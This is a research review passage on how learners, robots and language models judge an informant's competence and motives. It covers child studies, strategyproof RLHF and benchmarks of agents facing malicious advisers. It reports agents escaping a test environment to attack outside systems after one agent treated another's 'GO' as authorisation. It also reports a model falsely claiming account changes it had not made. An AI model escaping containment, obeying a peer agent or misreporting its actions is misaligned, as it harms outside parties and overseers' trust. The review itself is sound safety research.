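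Doing the opposite of what the teacher suggests works only because there are two boxes. With four, a teacher who is guessing is wrong three times out of four, so after one wrong tip the learner assigns a probability of 69% to guessing and 31% to deceit. The next box she points to has a 17% chance of holding the sweet, and each of the others has a 28% chance, hardly better than the 25% from picking at random. Even if the learner knew that the teacher was lying, the tip would rule out only one box.

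### Inferring the fact, the knowledge and the intent together

In the example, the learner could always open the boxes afterwards. Often it can't check, and has to judge the source and the claim at the same time. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model how young children might do this when they learn words. An informant gives an object the label $\ell$. The learner wants to know the correct label $s$, whether the informant is knowledgeable ($k = 1$) or not ($k = 0$), and whether she is trying to help ($h = 1$) or hinder ($h = -1$):

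$$P(s, k, h \mid \ell) \;\propto\; P(\ell \mid s, k, h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h)$$

The informant acts on her belief $b$ about the correct label, which the learner can't see, so the learner averages over the possibilities:

$$P(\ell \mid s, k, h) = \sum_b P(\ell \mid b, h)\,P(b \mid k, s)$$

Competence comes in through the second factor. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, and any other informant believes a label drawn at random. Benevolence comes in through the first:

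$$P(\ell \mid b, h) \;\propto\; P(b \mid \ell, h)^{h}$$

A helpful informant favours labels that lead the learner to share her belief. With $h = -1$ the expression is inverted, and she favours labels that lead the learner away from her belief. The expression closely resembles Ho and colleagues' formula for a pedagogical teacher, with a negative exponent for a teacher who wants to mislead. Yuan and colleagues had to tell their learner that its teacher was unhelpful, whereas this learner infers it.

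What the learner can infer with the model depends on what it already knows. If it knows that the object is a ball, it learns only about the informant from her label, but if it knows her well, it learns mostly about the object. A learner that knows neither can still learn something about both from several informants together.

In the two-box example, suppose two strangers, each with the probabilities above, independently point to the left box. Both would do so with probability 0.75² if the sweet is there and 0.25² if it isn't, so the learner is now 90% sure of the left box. The chance that the first stranger is a knowledgeable helper also rises from 60% to 72%, before either box is opened. If the two had pointed to different boxes, that chance would have fallen to 40%. These figures depend on the strangers choosing independently. If two deceivers had agreed beforehand to point to the same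 box, a learner who assumed they were independent would trust them just as much.

### Which findings about children the model explains

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments on preschool children. In the first, two informants named familiar objects such as a ball or a shoe, and the children chose which informant to ask about an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds strongly preferred an informant who had always been right to one who had always been wrong. Their preference was much weaker when the informants had been right 75% and 25% of the time, and the model shows the same pattern.

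The second experiment compared the children's own preschool teacher with a stranger. The children preferred the teacher at first, but switched to the stranger after seeing the teacher misname three familiar objects that the stranger named correctly. In the third experiment, all but one of a group of informants agreed which object a new word referred to. Children sided with the majority, and they slightly preferred a member of the majority to the dissenter when the two later disagreed about something else. In the model, this happens because people who don't know the answer seldom agree by chance. With four possible labels, three people guessing will all choose the same one only one time in 16.

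Only the fourth experiment varied what children knew about intent. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a piece of candy, and pointed to one of them. All the children followed its advice. After an experimenter warned them that the puppet was "a big liar" and always told lies, four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, but three-year-olds kept following the puppet.

A prior of 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness fitted the four-year-olds best, which is a mild expectation that people are knowledgeable and helpful. To fit the three-year-olds, Shafto and colleagues kept the prior for knowledge at 0.6, raised the one for helpfulness to 0.9, and made both harder to shift. On this account, the younger children can reason about intent but start out so sure that people are helpful that a warning isn't enough. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that these children might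 simply not know what "liar" means. In a separate study, though, three-year-olds trusted an informant who had said nothing informative as much as one who had been accurate, as one would expect of children who assume the best of everybody.

The model fits the four-year-olds' choices well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the fit is flexible because the researchers set some of the priors by hand. They chose the priors for the familiar teacher and the lying puppet to reflect what the children had experienced or heard. So the model, like the children, didn't have to discover that the puppet was a liar. Shafto and colleagues also say that neither knowledge nor intent alone can explain the results, but they give no figures for these simpler models. In three of the four experiments, a child who tracked only competence would presumably have behaved much the same.

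Competence involves more than accuracy. An informant who is often wrong but always warns you when she is unsure may be more useful than one who is right more often but equally confident about everything. In *Do I know that you know what you know?*, Buchsbaum, Bridgers and colleagues (2012) argue that a learner should consider an informant's past accuracy, how certain she says she is, and perhaps how well her stated certainty matches what she knows.

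### A robot that expects some people to trick it

In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) built a similar ability into Pepper, a humanoid robot that talks and recognises faces. They copied an experiment in which 90 children aged three to five watched an adult give someone good or bad advice about where to find a sticker, then received advice from the same adult. Only the five-year-olds distinguished the "helpers" from the "trickers".

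The robot sat across a table from one person at a time, with two positions marked on a mat:

1. The robot took pictures of the person's face so that it could recognise her later.
2. She put a sticker on one of the two positions and told the robot where to look. Helpers always told the truth, and trickers always lied.
3. The robot followed the advice, saw whether the sticker was there, and stored the episode. They repeated this six times, with the sticker three times in each position.
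4. From the six episodes, the robot estimated the probabilities in a small Bayesian network for that person. The network links what she believes, what she says, what the robot believes and where it looks.
5. When she gave new advice, the robot used her network to decide whether to follow it, and updated the network afterwards.

The researchers tested two versions of the robot. When a tip turned out to be false, the "mature" version recorded that the person had believed one thing and said the other, while the "immature" version recorded that she had believed what she said. The mature robot then followed the helper's advice and went against the tricker's, each with probability 0.65. The immature robot followed both with probability 0.65. When the robots had, in effect, to predict what the tricker would say, the mature one gave a 62% probability to a false tip and the immature one gave 62% to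 a true tip.

This matches the pattern in the children, but the design nearly guarantees it. The two versions differ in how they record a false tip, and the researchers wrote that rule. A robot that just counted how often each person had been right, and did the opposite of what anyone right less than half the time advised, would have made the same choices as the mature robot.

Vinanzi and colleagues say that estimating the informant's belief allows the robot to tell trickery from an honest mistake. Their experiment doesn't show this, because everyone in it knew where the sticker was. The mature robot interprets every false tip as a lie, so it would apparently classify a well-meaning person who made a mistake because of poor eyesight as a "tricker". In terms of the two boxes, it has no category for an informant who is guessing.

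The test was also very small, with two positions and six training rounds per person. All the informants were perfectly consistent, and the paper doesn't say how many people took part. Even a network trained on 10,000 helpful episodes gave only a 75% chance that the next tip would be true.

Pepper also judged strangers, building a network for each new person from ten episodes based on its memories of other people. Older events counted for less, and surprising ones, such as a betrayal by somebody who had always been honest, counted up to three times. In simulations, robots that had mostly met trickers distrusted newcomers, and those that had mostly met helpers trusted them. The robot thus learns its prior from experience, whereas Shafto and colleagues had to fit one. This prior can be unfair to a newcomer, because a robot whose ten episodes were all lies would need more than ten honest tips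 from her before it began to trust her.

### A robot that learns names from two people

*A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind* (Patacchiola and Cangelosi, 2022) connects a model of informants to a system that learns by trial and error, and runs it on iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. The robot learns from a Bayesian network's estimate of the likely cost of an answer, rather than from rewards for right answers. In an earlier version, described in *A developmental model of trust in humanoid robots* (Patacchiola, 2018), the cost depends on the informant's reputation, whether she agrees with the robot, and how confident the robot is.

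The thesis describes a test in which a caregiver first taught the robot the names of a few common things, such as a ball, a cup and a dog. Two other people then named these objects, one always correctly and one always incorrectly, and the robot updated a reputation for each person. When the caregiver asked who had been bad at answering, the robot recalled the reputations and named the unreliable person. Finally, both people offered a name for an object that the robot had never seen, and the caregiver asked the robot for the object's name.

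The robot performed similarly to three- and four-year-old children. Both age groups could say who was unreliable, but only the four-year-olds reliably used the name that the better informant had given. This gap between knowing whom to trust and acting on it is the most interesting result, because language models have shown a similar gap between prediction and action. But once again, one informant was always right and the other always wrong. Somebody who misnames a ball every time might be ignorant or joking, and a single reputation doesn't distinguish the two.

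In *The collaborative mind*, Vinanzi, Cangelosi and Goerick (2021) combine trust with reading people's intentions from their actions, and argue that a robot needs both to collaborate with people. This is a more promising direction than another experiment with a helper and a tricker, because it could give a robot evidence about a person's motives beyond their track record.

A learner probably can't tell from a teacher's face whether she means well, and would do better to ask what she stands to gain. Sperber and colleagues cite studies in which people who judged the trustworthiness of a face in a tenth of a second agreed closely with people who had as long as they liked, but this agreement doesn't show that their impressions were right. Even trained observers are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, including the lies of three-year-olds.

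### Weighing demonstrators by skill

Many systems that learn from several people ignore motives and estimate only skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) describes a method that learns a policy and the demonstrators' expertise together, without anyone labelling who is good. Expertise can vary with the situation, so the method can learn the opening of a chess game from one player and the endgame from another. It did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess. The final reward was 7% higher on average, and up to 60% higher.

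These gains are worthwhile and don't require any theory of mind. If everyone is attempting the same task and all that matters is who does it well, modelling their motives doesn't help. Unlike the robots above, the method can also treat one person as competent at some things and not at others.

A simple version of the idea assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows the good policy $\pi^*$ with probability $\rho_i$ and otherwise picks one of the $|A|$ available actions at random:

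$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

The learner looks for the policy and the skill levels that make all the demonstrations most probable. The formula can't represent a demonstrator who is worse than random, so someone who always does the wrong thing on purpose gets $\rho_i = 0$, just like someone who knows nothing, and the learner discards her demonstrations. When there are only two boxes, the learner therefore ignores a liar even though it could find the right box by doing the opposite of what she advises.

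Skilled people with other goals cause a different problem. Suppose a delivery robot learns its way around a building from recordings of ten employees, seven walking to the canteen and three to the loading bay. The single policy that best fits the recordings leads to the canteen, so the robot will rate the seven as experts and the three as clumsy. If its job is to deliver to the loading bay, it has learned from the wrong people. Without labels or a reward, its estimate of a person's skill mostly measures how closely that person's behaviour matches everyone else's. Inferring goals, as in the treasure hunt, would deal with this case because the robot would find two groups of competent people who want different things.

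### Demonstrators with something to gain

The deceiver in the two-box example is easy to catch because she always lies. A cleverer deceiver would tell the truth about a box that hardly matters and lie about the one that does. After a single right tip, the learner in the table rules out that the teacher is a deceiver and expects her next tip to be right 90% of the time. If half of all deceivers open with the truth and then lie, the learner should still see a 6% chance that she is a deceiver and expect her next tip to be right 84% of the time. That chance may be enough to justify checking the tip when the second box contains something valuable.

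Shafto and colleagues recognise this limit and leave to future work the informants who sometimes tell the truth in order to mislead. Such an informant has to model what the learner concludes from each tip, so the learner has to model a teacher who is modelling the learner, as in pedagogical reasoning but with opposed interests. More simply, the learner can give more weight to tips that were right when the speaker would have gained by lying, because a true statement is weak evidence of honesty if the speaker had nothing to gain from a lie.

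Strategic behaviour also matters for language models, because developers often train them on people's judgements of which of two answers is better (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A rater who wants the model to share her views can exaggerate them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods give raters a reason to misreport, and that a single strategic rater can do arbitrarily large damage to how well the resulting model serves everyone.

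Their remedy is to separately estimate what each rater wants and take a median, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. This doesn't require judging anyone's motives. Suppose five people think that an answer deserves 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 points. The average is 5.6. If the last person claims 10 instead of 7, the average rises to 6.2, closer to what she wants, but the median stays at 6, so with the median she gains nothing by exaggerating.

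Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method that gives raters no reason to lie must do $k$ times worse than the best policy, where $k$ is the number of raters. Their method is only approximately proof against lying, but under certain conditions on the data it approaches the best policy as the number of raters and judgements grows. It also needs several raters whose interests don't all favour the same outcome. A robot with only one teacher can't take a median, so it has to form some view of what she knows and wants.

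## How language models weigh a source's motives

Unlike the robot with only one teacher, a language model usually takes in text from many sources, including users, web pages, adverts and other agents, and knows little about most of them. Shafto and colleagues gave their learner a variable for how likely an informant was to want to help, so they could read off its estimate. Language models are not built with an explicit model of their teachers, so researchers instead give them advice from sources with different motives and measure how much their answers or actions change.

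In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) had agents pick the best of four adverts for the same item, such as a 1969 convertible, while an adviser commented on the choice. An agent can fail in three ways. It can accept bad advice, for example by buying a suspiciously cheap car that the adviser recommends. It can reject good advice, for example by picking another car when an honest adviser points out the best deal. Or it can rate the suspiciously cheap car as a bad buy when asked, then buy it anyway. Making agents more suspicious could reduce the first failure, but it makes the second more likely and may do nothing about the third.

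### How much a commission should matter

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compare language models with a rational listener, using a psychological model by Kerem Oktar and colleagues. In this model, a speaker weighs what the listener would gain from an action $a$ against what she would gain herself:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = \lambda R_L(a) + (1-\lambda) R_S(a)$$

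$R_L$ is the listener's reward and $R_S$ the speaker's. The speaker's benevolence $\lambda$ runs from 0, for someone purely selfish, to 1, for someone purely altruistic. She imagines a literal listener who takes her at her word, and who would take action $a$ with probability $\pi_L(a \mid u)$ after hearing her say $u$. She then chooses what to say with probability

$$P_S(u) \;\propto\; \exp\Big\{\beta_S \sum_a R_{\text{joint}}(a)\, \pi_L(a \mid u)\Big\}.$$

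A vigilant listener uses Bayes' rule to infer how good an action is from what a speaker says, averaging over whatever the listener doesn't know about the speaker's benevolence and reward. A pragmatic learner reasons the same way about a teacher, but the vigilant listener also considers that the speaker may want something for herself.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2 to the listener. The speaker can recommend it, in which case a literal listener buys it, or keep quiet, in which case nothing happens. Set $\beta_S$ to 1, and let a commission be worth 4 to her. After a recommendation, the probability that the product is good is:

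| | No commission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Close friend ($\lambda = 0.9$) | 86% | 82% |
| Acquaintance ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 73% | 57% |

A commission hardly weakens a close friend's recommendation, because she would seldom recommend something bad for money. When an acquaintance is paid to recommend something, the recommendation is little more informative than a coin toss.

Wu and colleagues tested this with recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The speaker was a stranger, a neighbour, a friend or a lover, and was paid one of four amounts between $0 and $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, the language model rated the recommended option, the speaker's trustworthiness and how attractive the payment was to her. The researchers put the trustworthiness and payment ratings into the rational model and checked how well its predictions matched the language model's ratings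 of the recommended option.

The correlation with the rational model was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These four models correlated even more strongly with human participants, at 0.92 to 0.94. For three small open models, the correlation with the rational model was only 0.29 to 0.61.

Models trained to reason at length did worse than one might expect. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 did well when it received the recommendation itself (0.79), but its correlation fell to −0.14 when it advised a user who had received one, which is the usual role for an assistant.

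These correlations measure whether a model's ratings are consistent with one another. A model that trusted strangers more than friends, and believed them more, would also score well. The comparison with people guards against this, but neither measure shows that the model would choose better products.

### Three hundred sponsored videos

A model can hardly miss the speaker's relationship to the listener or her payment when the prompt states both. Wu and colleagues therefore took 300 sponsorship segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand and product names. They had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rate the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how good the deal was for the channel.

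The correlation with the rational model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt asking the language model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives. This raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of language model and prompt, significantly in eight. The largest rise was for GPT-4o, from about zero to 0.31, still far below its 0.91 in the simpler test.

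Distraction seems to explain part of the drop, since the models were generally more consistent on the shortest transcripts than on the longest. In a few of these comparisons, though, the published correlations are zero to 14 or more decimal places, which looks more like a failed fit than a result. The test itself may also account for some of the drop. Every channel had been paid to promote its product, so motives varied much less than they do between a lover who gets nothing and a stranger who gets $1,000, and correlations shrink when there is less variation. The models also gave each rating once, in a separate conversation. In the earlier test they rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, and Wu and colleagues repeated it 10 to 80 times. The results show that the models' judgements of adverts are poorly connected to their judgements of motives, but the models probably lost less vigilance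 than the fall from 0.91 suggests.

*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) claims that a more detailed prompt works better. The paper moves the tests to language teaching, where tutors with different incentives recommend translations. Its prompt tells the model to reason step by step about what the tutor stands to gain and whether she cares more about quick success or lasting understanding. In the simple test, the paper reports a correlation of 0.94 with the rational model, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o. On transcripts of real lessons, it reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.35, compared with 0.14 to 0.31 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simpler reminder about motives.

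This comparison isn't reliable. In the simple test, all ten models' scores without the new prompt match Wu and colleagues' to three decimal places, although one study is about translation tutors and the other about finance, property and medicine. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude on real lessons likewise match their scores on sponsored videos. New measurements on a different task would not coincide like this. Also, when Chen and colleagues replaced their structured prompt with a plain instruction to consider the speaker's motives, agreement with people fell to 0.78, well below the 0.94 listed for GPT-4o with no special prompt. Something besides the prompt must account for that difference, so the reported gain may not come from the prompt either.

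Chen and colleagues also had models estimate how much a lesson would improve a learner's translation, and compared the estimates with experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.41 with their prompt, and 0.22 for GPT-4o. This would be useful if it holds up, but the models were only judging teaching, and nobody in either study learned or bought anything on a model's advice.

### Agents that follow advice they rate as bad

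Robinson and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks. An incident in July 2026 prompted their study. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test. Another then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code.

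Besides choosing among adverts, the agents in the experiments had to find a safe download through a network of real scam and virus sites, or choose which of four proposed code changes would fix a security hole. There were 24 tasks. The adviser was GPT-5, which had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. The agents had no information about it except that it was an external adviser making suggestions.

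The agents were six models from 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. They solved 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with an honest adviser and 31% with a malicious one. At these rates, an agent would solve more tasks by ignoring all advice if more than about a third of its advisers were malicious.

Models that did well alone did not always resist bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the download tasks alone and none with the malicious adviser, but in the coding tasks the same kind of adviser lowered its success rate by only 10 percentage points. Honest advice in the shopping tasks lowered its success rate from 70% to 60%, while every other model improved to at least 90%.

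Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised actions from −1 (completely against the objective) to 1 (ideal). The malicious adviser's suggestions averaged −0.47 and the honest adviser's 0.54. The models could evidently tell good suggestions from bad ones, so Robinson and colleagues attribute the failures to naive trust. They suggest that models may have learned this trust from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards satisfying the user, but they didn't compare models with and without that training.

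Their remedy, a "vigilance harness", separates judging the advice from reading it. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends. A second, which omits the adviser's argument, gives that action a value $v$ between −1 and 1. A third asks the agent what it would do without advice. The harness keeps an estimate $\lambda$ of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5 and rises or falls with the ratings. If the agent's own choice differs from the advised one, the harness follows the advice only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\tau$, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

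| Tasks solved | No advice | Malicious adviser | Honest adviser | Harness, malicious adviser | Harness, honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe download (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% | 71% | 67% |
| Code changes (10) | 67% | 41% | 98% | 63% | 83% |
| Adverts (10) | 68% | 22% | 92% | 67% | 72% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% | 67% | 74% |

The harness more than doubles the success rate with a malicious adviser, but its results are close to the 71% that an agent ignoring all advice would score with either adviser. The harness mostly replaces the error of following bad advice with the error of ignoring good advice.

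The arithmetic of the harness explains why. With Robinson and colleagues' settings, the first rating changes the estimate to

$$\lambda = 0.5 + \frac{v\,|v|}{4},$$

which can't exceed 0.75. Agents make only one choice in the shopping and coding tasks, so an agent with $\tau = 0.7$ will follow advice there only if it rates the action above 0.89. With $\tau = 0.8$ it never will.

Robinson and colleagues also tried $\tau = 0.5$, which in these tasks means following any advice that the model rates above zero. The agents then solved 57% of the shopping and coding tasks with a malicious adviser and 97% with an honest one. If half of the advisers are honest, that averages 77%, compared with 67% for ignoring them all. This is the study's best evidence that judging advice can improve performance, but it comes from only 20 tasks. The same setting failed in the download tasks, where the agents solved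 only 33% even with honest advice. The models had given the right links an average value of only 0.05, presumably because everything on those sites looked dangerous.

The 57% also allows a rough estimate of how often the models recognised bad advice. The agents solve about 67% of these tasks when they choose for themselves, so the harness must have rejected the malicious suggestions about five times out of six. When the agents read the advice directly, they solved only 31%. They may have recognised the bad advice and followed it anyway, or the adviser's argument, which the harness hides from the model that does the rating, may have convinced them that the advice was good. The models also rated the action, not the adviser, so their ratings don't show that they had worked out what the adviser wanted.

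A simple warning that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative had a smaller effect. It raised the success rate with a malicious adviser to 49%, lowered it with an honest one to 76%, and made almost no difference when the bad advice was about code. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the warning worked better than the harness because the models were worse at recognising bad moves.

### Why resistance is the wrong score

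If a test used only malicious advisers, an agent that ignored everybody would come out on top. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, avoid this by having users challenge a model both when it is right and when it is wrong. They use signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be how often the model gives in to a user who is right, and $F$ how often it gives in to a user who is wrong. Then

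$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity $d'$ is zero if the model gives in equally often to both users. The bias $c$ is negative if the model gives in easily and positive if it is stubborn. Three invented agents show the difference:

| | Gives in to a wrong user | Gives in to a right user | $d'$ | $c$ |
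|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Cautious | 10% | 50% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |

Scoring agents by resistance gives the cautious and stubborn agents the same score, although only the cautious one can learn from a user. It also puts the compliant agent far below the cautious one, although the two discriminate equally well.

Basta and colleagues tested seven models on questions about law, health, science and mathematics, using only questions that a model answered the same way every time. The user then disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time and had a $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8. Three sizes of Ministral 3 gave in 53% to 81% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 55% to 97%, and all four had a $d'$ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in almost always,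 whoever was right. The pressure made the difference, since the model changed a correct answer just 4% of the time when it was only asked to double-check.

When a user cited a textbook instead of simply disagreeing, five of the seven models were more likely to give in, and four of them were worse at telling whether the user was right. Stronger wording had little effect on most models, though the GPT-6 models gave in less often to more forceful statements.

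Basta and colleagues also tried to make three of the models more vigilant. They prompted the models to treat insistence or claims of expertise as a reason to check an answer again, and to change it only if the check or a good argument supported the change. When a wrong user claimed authority, the prompt reduced Llama's rate of giving in from 97% to 11%. But when the user was right, the rate also fell, from 99% to 38%, which a test of resistance alone would miss. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the prompt helps Llama only if users who challenge it are right less than about 59% of the time. The prompt made GPT-6 Luna less likely to give in but no better at telling right users from wrong ones, and it hardly changed how often Ministral 3B gave in.

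In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations each, DeepSeek, Llama, Ministral 14B and both GPT-6 models never made or claimed to make a change without confirmation, and each acted on at least 98% of confirmed requests. Llama did better here than it had on questions, perhaps because the system message settled what to do, so the agent didn't have to judge the user.

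The two smaller Ministral models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B made the change without confirmation in 36% of conversations where the user claimed authority, and in at most 5% under any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B made unconfirmed changes in only 1.3% of conversations, but it refused half of the confirmed requests, and in another 20% of them it told the user that it had made the change when it hadn't.

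*Beyond Skepticism* has the same problem with its scoring. In one experiment, a teacher either deliberately corrects a student's translation or accidentally reveals her own. Chen and colleagues score a model as more vigilant when it learns less from the correction, even when teacher and student share the reward. Distrust makes sense if the teacher is a rival, but if she wants the student to succeed, her deliberate correction should be at least as informative as something she reveals by accident, so a model that discounts it is rejecting good advice.

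### Reading motives or reacting to words?

A language model could discount paid recommendations without inferring anyone's motives. Its training data presumably includes many warnings about salespeople, so it might have learned to associate "stranger" and "$1,000" with doubtful claims. A rule that subtracts a fixed amount for each cue would probably correlate quite well with the rational model over Wu and colleagues' 16 combinations.

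The two explanations differ in how the cues combine. In the worked example, a commission lowers the listener's confidence by 4 percentage points if the speaker is a close friend and by 17 if she is an acquaintance. A fixed penalty for money would lower it equally in both cases. A correlation over all 16 speakers doesn't isolate this difference.

Wu and colleagues' first experiment provides another control by comparing advice with spied answers. Two players had to work out the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. One player saw a clearer image, and the other either received her advice or spied on her answer. A model that understands motives should distrust a rival's advice but not her private answer, since being a rival doesn't make that answer less accurate. As second players, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards a spied answer than towards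 advice, as people do. Both models were also more easily influenced when the players shared the reward than when the players competed.

Chen and colleagues report the four conditions separately in their version of the experiment. When teacher and student became rivals, GPT-4o's shift towards a deliberately taught translation fell from 0.28 to 0.19, and its shift towards an accidentally revealed one fell almost as much, from 0.41 to 0.33. The similar drops look more like a general distrust of rivals than reasoning about why the teacher spoke, though the doubts about the paper's other figures apply here too.

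Basta and colleagues control for wording most strictly. The user says the same thing whether she is right or wrong, so a model can't use her wording to tell the two apart. The GPT-6 models must therefore have reconsidered the question. This shows that they can check content, but the test doesn't involve the user's motives, and a model could do equally well by working out the answer and ignoring who is speaking.

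Citations are an exception, because Basta and colleagues used real textbooks when the user was right and invented ones when she was wrong. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them to tell more reliably when she was right. Four models instead became less reliable at this, so they seem to have responded to the presence of a reference whether or not it was real.

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) argues that a model can reach the same moral verdict as people while attributing different motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares how Gemma 4 12B, four Claude models and people rate motives. If models do see too little malice, that would fit Robinson and colleagues' explanation that agents trust advisers too readily, and the models would resemble the three-year-olds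 who kept following the lying puppet.

A stronger test would leave the motive out of the prompt and let the model infer it from behaviour. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues take this approach in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, using two games from cognitive science to test whether models can predict what players will do from motives such as greed or risk aversion. A model that can't predict a greedy player's actions without being told she is greedy has little chance of discounting her advice, though the two tasks are different.

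Newer models might also do better on the original tests. Wu and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and Chen and colleagues used the same ones. Robinson and colleagues and Basta and colleagues included models from 2026 but used their own tasks, so their results don't show whether a current model would still stop accounting for a YouTuber's motives halfway through a long advert, or whether reasoning models are still worse at this when they advise a user.

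## Whether theory-of-mind modules change what trained agents achieve

A theory-of-mind module is an extra part of an agent, like the vigilance harness, but it models other agents instead of judging their advice. Researchers have mostly tested these modules in games where agents compete or cooperate with their peers. This evidence applies only partly to learning from a teacher, because a learner that predicts its teacher's next move still has to work out what the move reveals about the task, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player who predicts rock only has to play paper.

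### Three ways to build in a model of others

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents it had not encountered in training. Its character net compresses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and its mental-state net does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction net uses both lists and the current state of the world to estimate the probability of each possible next action and the probability that the agent will pick up each object.

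In the simplest test, each agent had fixed habits, such as nearly always moving left, and ToMnet learned how much to infer from a single move. Suppose an agent with five possible actions steps left once. Exact Bayesian inference gives a 96% chance that its next step will also be left if it comes from the most predictable population Rabinowitz and colleagues used, and 25% if it comes from the most erratic. ToMnet's predictions came close to exact Bayesian inference for whichever population it had trained on. In later experiments, it also predicted the behaviour of agents with false beliefs.

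ToMnet only observes other agents and has no policy of its own, so the experiments measure how well it predicts and can't show whether prediction helps an agent act. It was also given the whole map and every action, which a robot usually wouldn't have.

Another design trains the acting agent itself to make predictions. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) gave a reinforcement learner an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective, for predicting what it would see next from its current view and its own action. The policy never receives this prediction. It benefits because it shares early layers with the predictor and can use what those layers learn about the scene. If another agent is in view, a good prediction has to include where that agent will go.

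Language-model agents can do the modelling in words. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent whose theory-of-mind module works like this:

1. The language model reads a record of past play, along with its best earlier guesses, and writes a new hypothesis about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock".
2. It predicts the player's next choice under each of the leading hypotheses.
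3. After the players meet, the program raises the value of every hypothesis that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
4. The language model writes a plan based on the best hypothesis, and another module turns the plan into movements.

The value $V$ of a hypothesis changes by

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V),$$

where $r$ is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one. A hypothesis counts as validated while $V$ is at least 0.7. If it starts at 0, it needs four correct predictions in a row, which take it to 0.76, and a single mistake then drops it to 0.23. To stay above the threshold on average, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. If no hypothesis qualifies, the agent plans with its latest guess.

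### Hypothetical Minds against its own parts

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds, running on GPT-4, in a collection of multi-agent games called Melting Pot. The most useful baseline, PlanReAct, also plans before it acts and has the same architecture except for the theory-of-mind module. Hypothetical Minds earned more than every baseline in all nine scenarios of a rock, paper, scissors game in which players first collect matching resources. In a cooking game, its advantage was clearest with partners who did useful work. The other language-model agents did fairly well when the partner did nothing, as one would expect if the module helps by modelling partners.

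It did less well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. It earned more than the other language-model agents, but OPRE, a reinforcement-learning method, earned the most. Cross and colleagues point out that fixed rules such as tit-for-tat do well in this game without inferring anything about the other player, and that their agent wasted time walking to distant resources.

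They then took the module apart, running five versions for five episodes in each rock, paper, scissors scenario:

- The simplest version asks for the hypothesis and the plan in one prompt and never checks its guesses.
- A version that asks for them in separate prompts consistently did better.
- Adding the checking of hypotheses improved results again, and so did letting the model revise its best guesses. Both of these versions averaged more than 10 points in every scenario.
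- A version that kept the checking and revising but dropped the prompts about the other player's mind did very well against opponents that adapt, and poorly against opponents that always follow the same strategy.

Cross and colleagues take the last result as a sign that explicit theory of mind is crucial for recognising fixed behaviour. This is odd, because recognising fixed behaviour requires theory of mind least. An agent could beat an opponent that always plays rock by counting its moves, but none of the tested versions relied only on counting.

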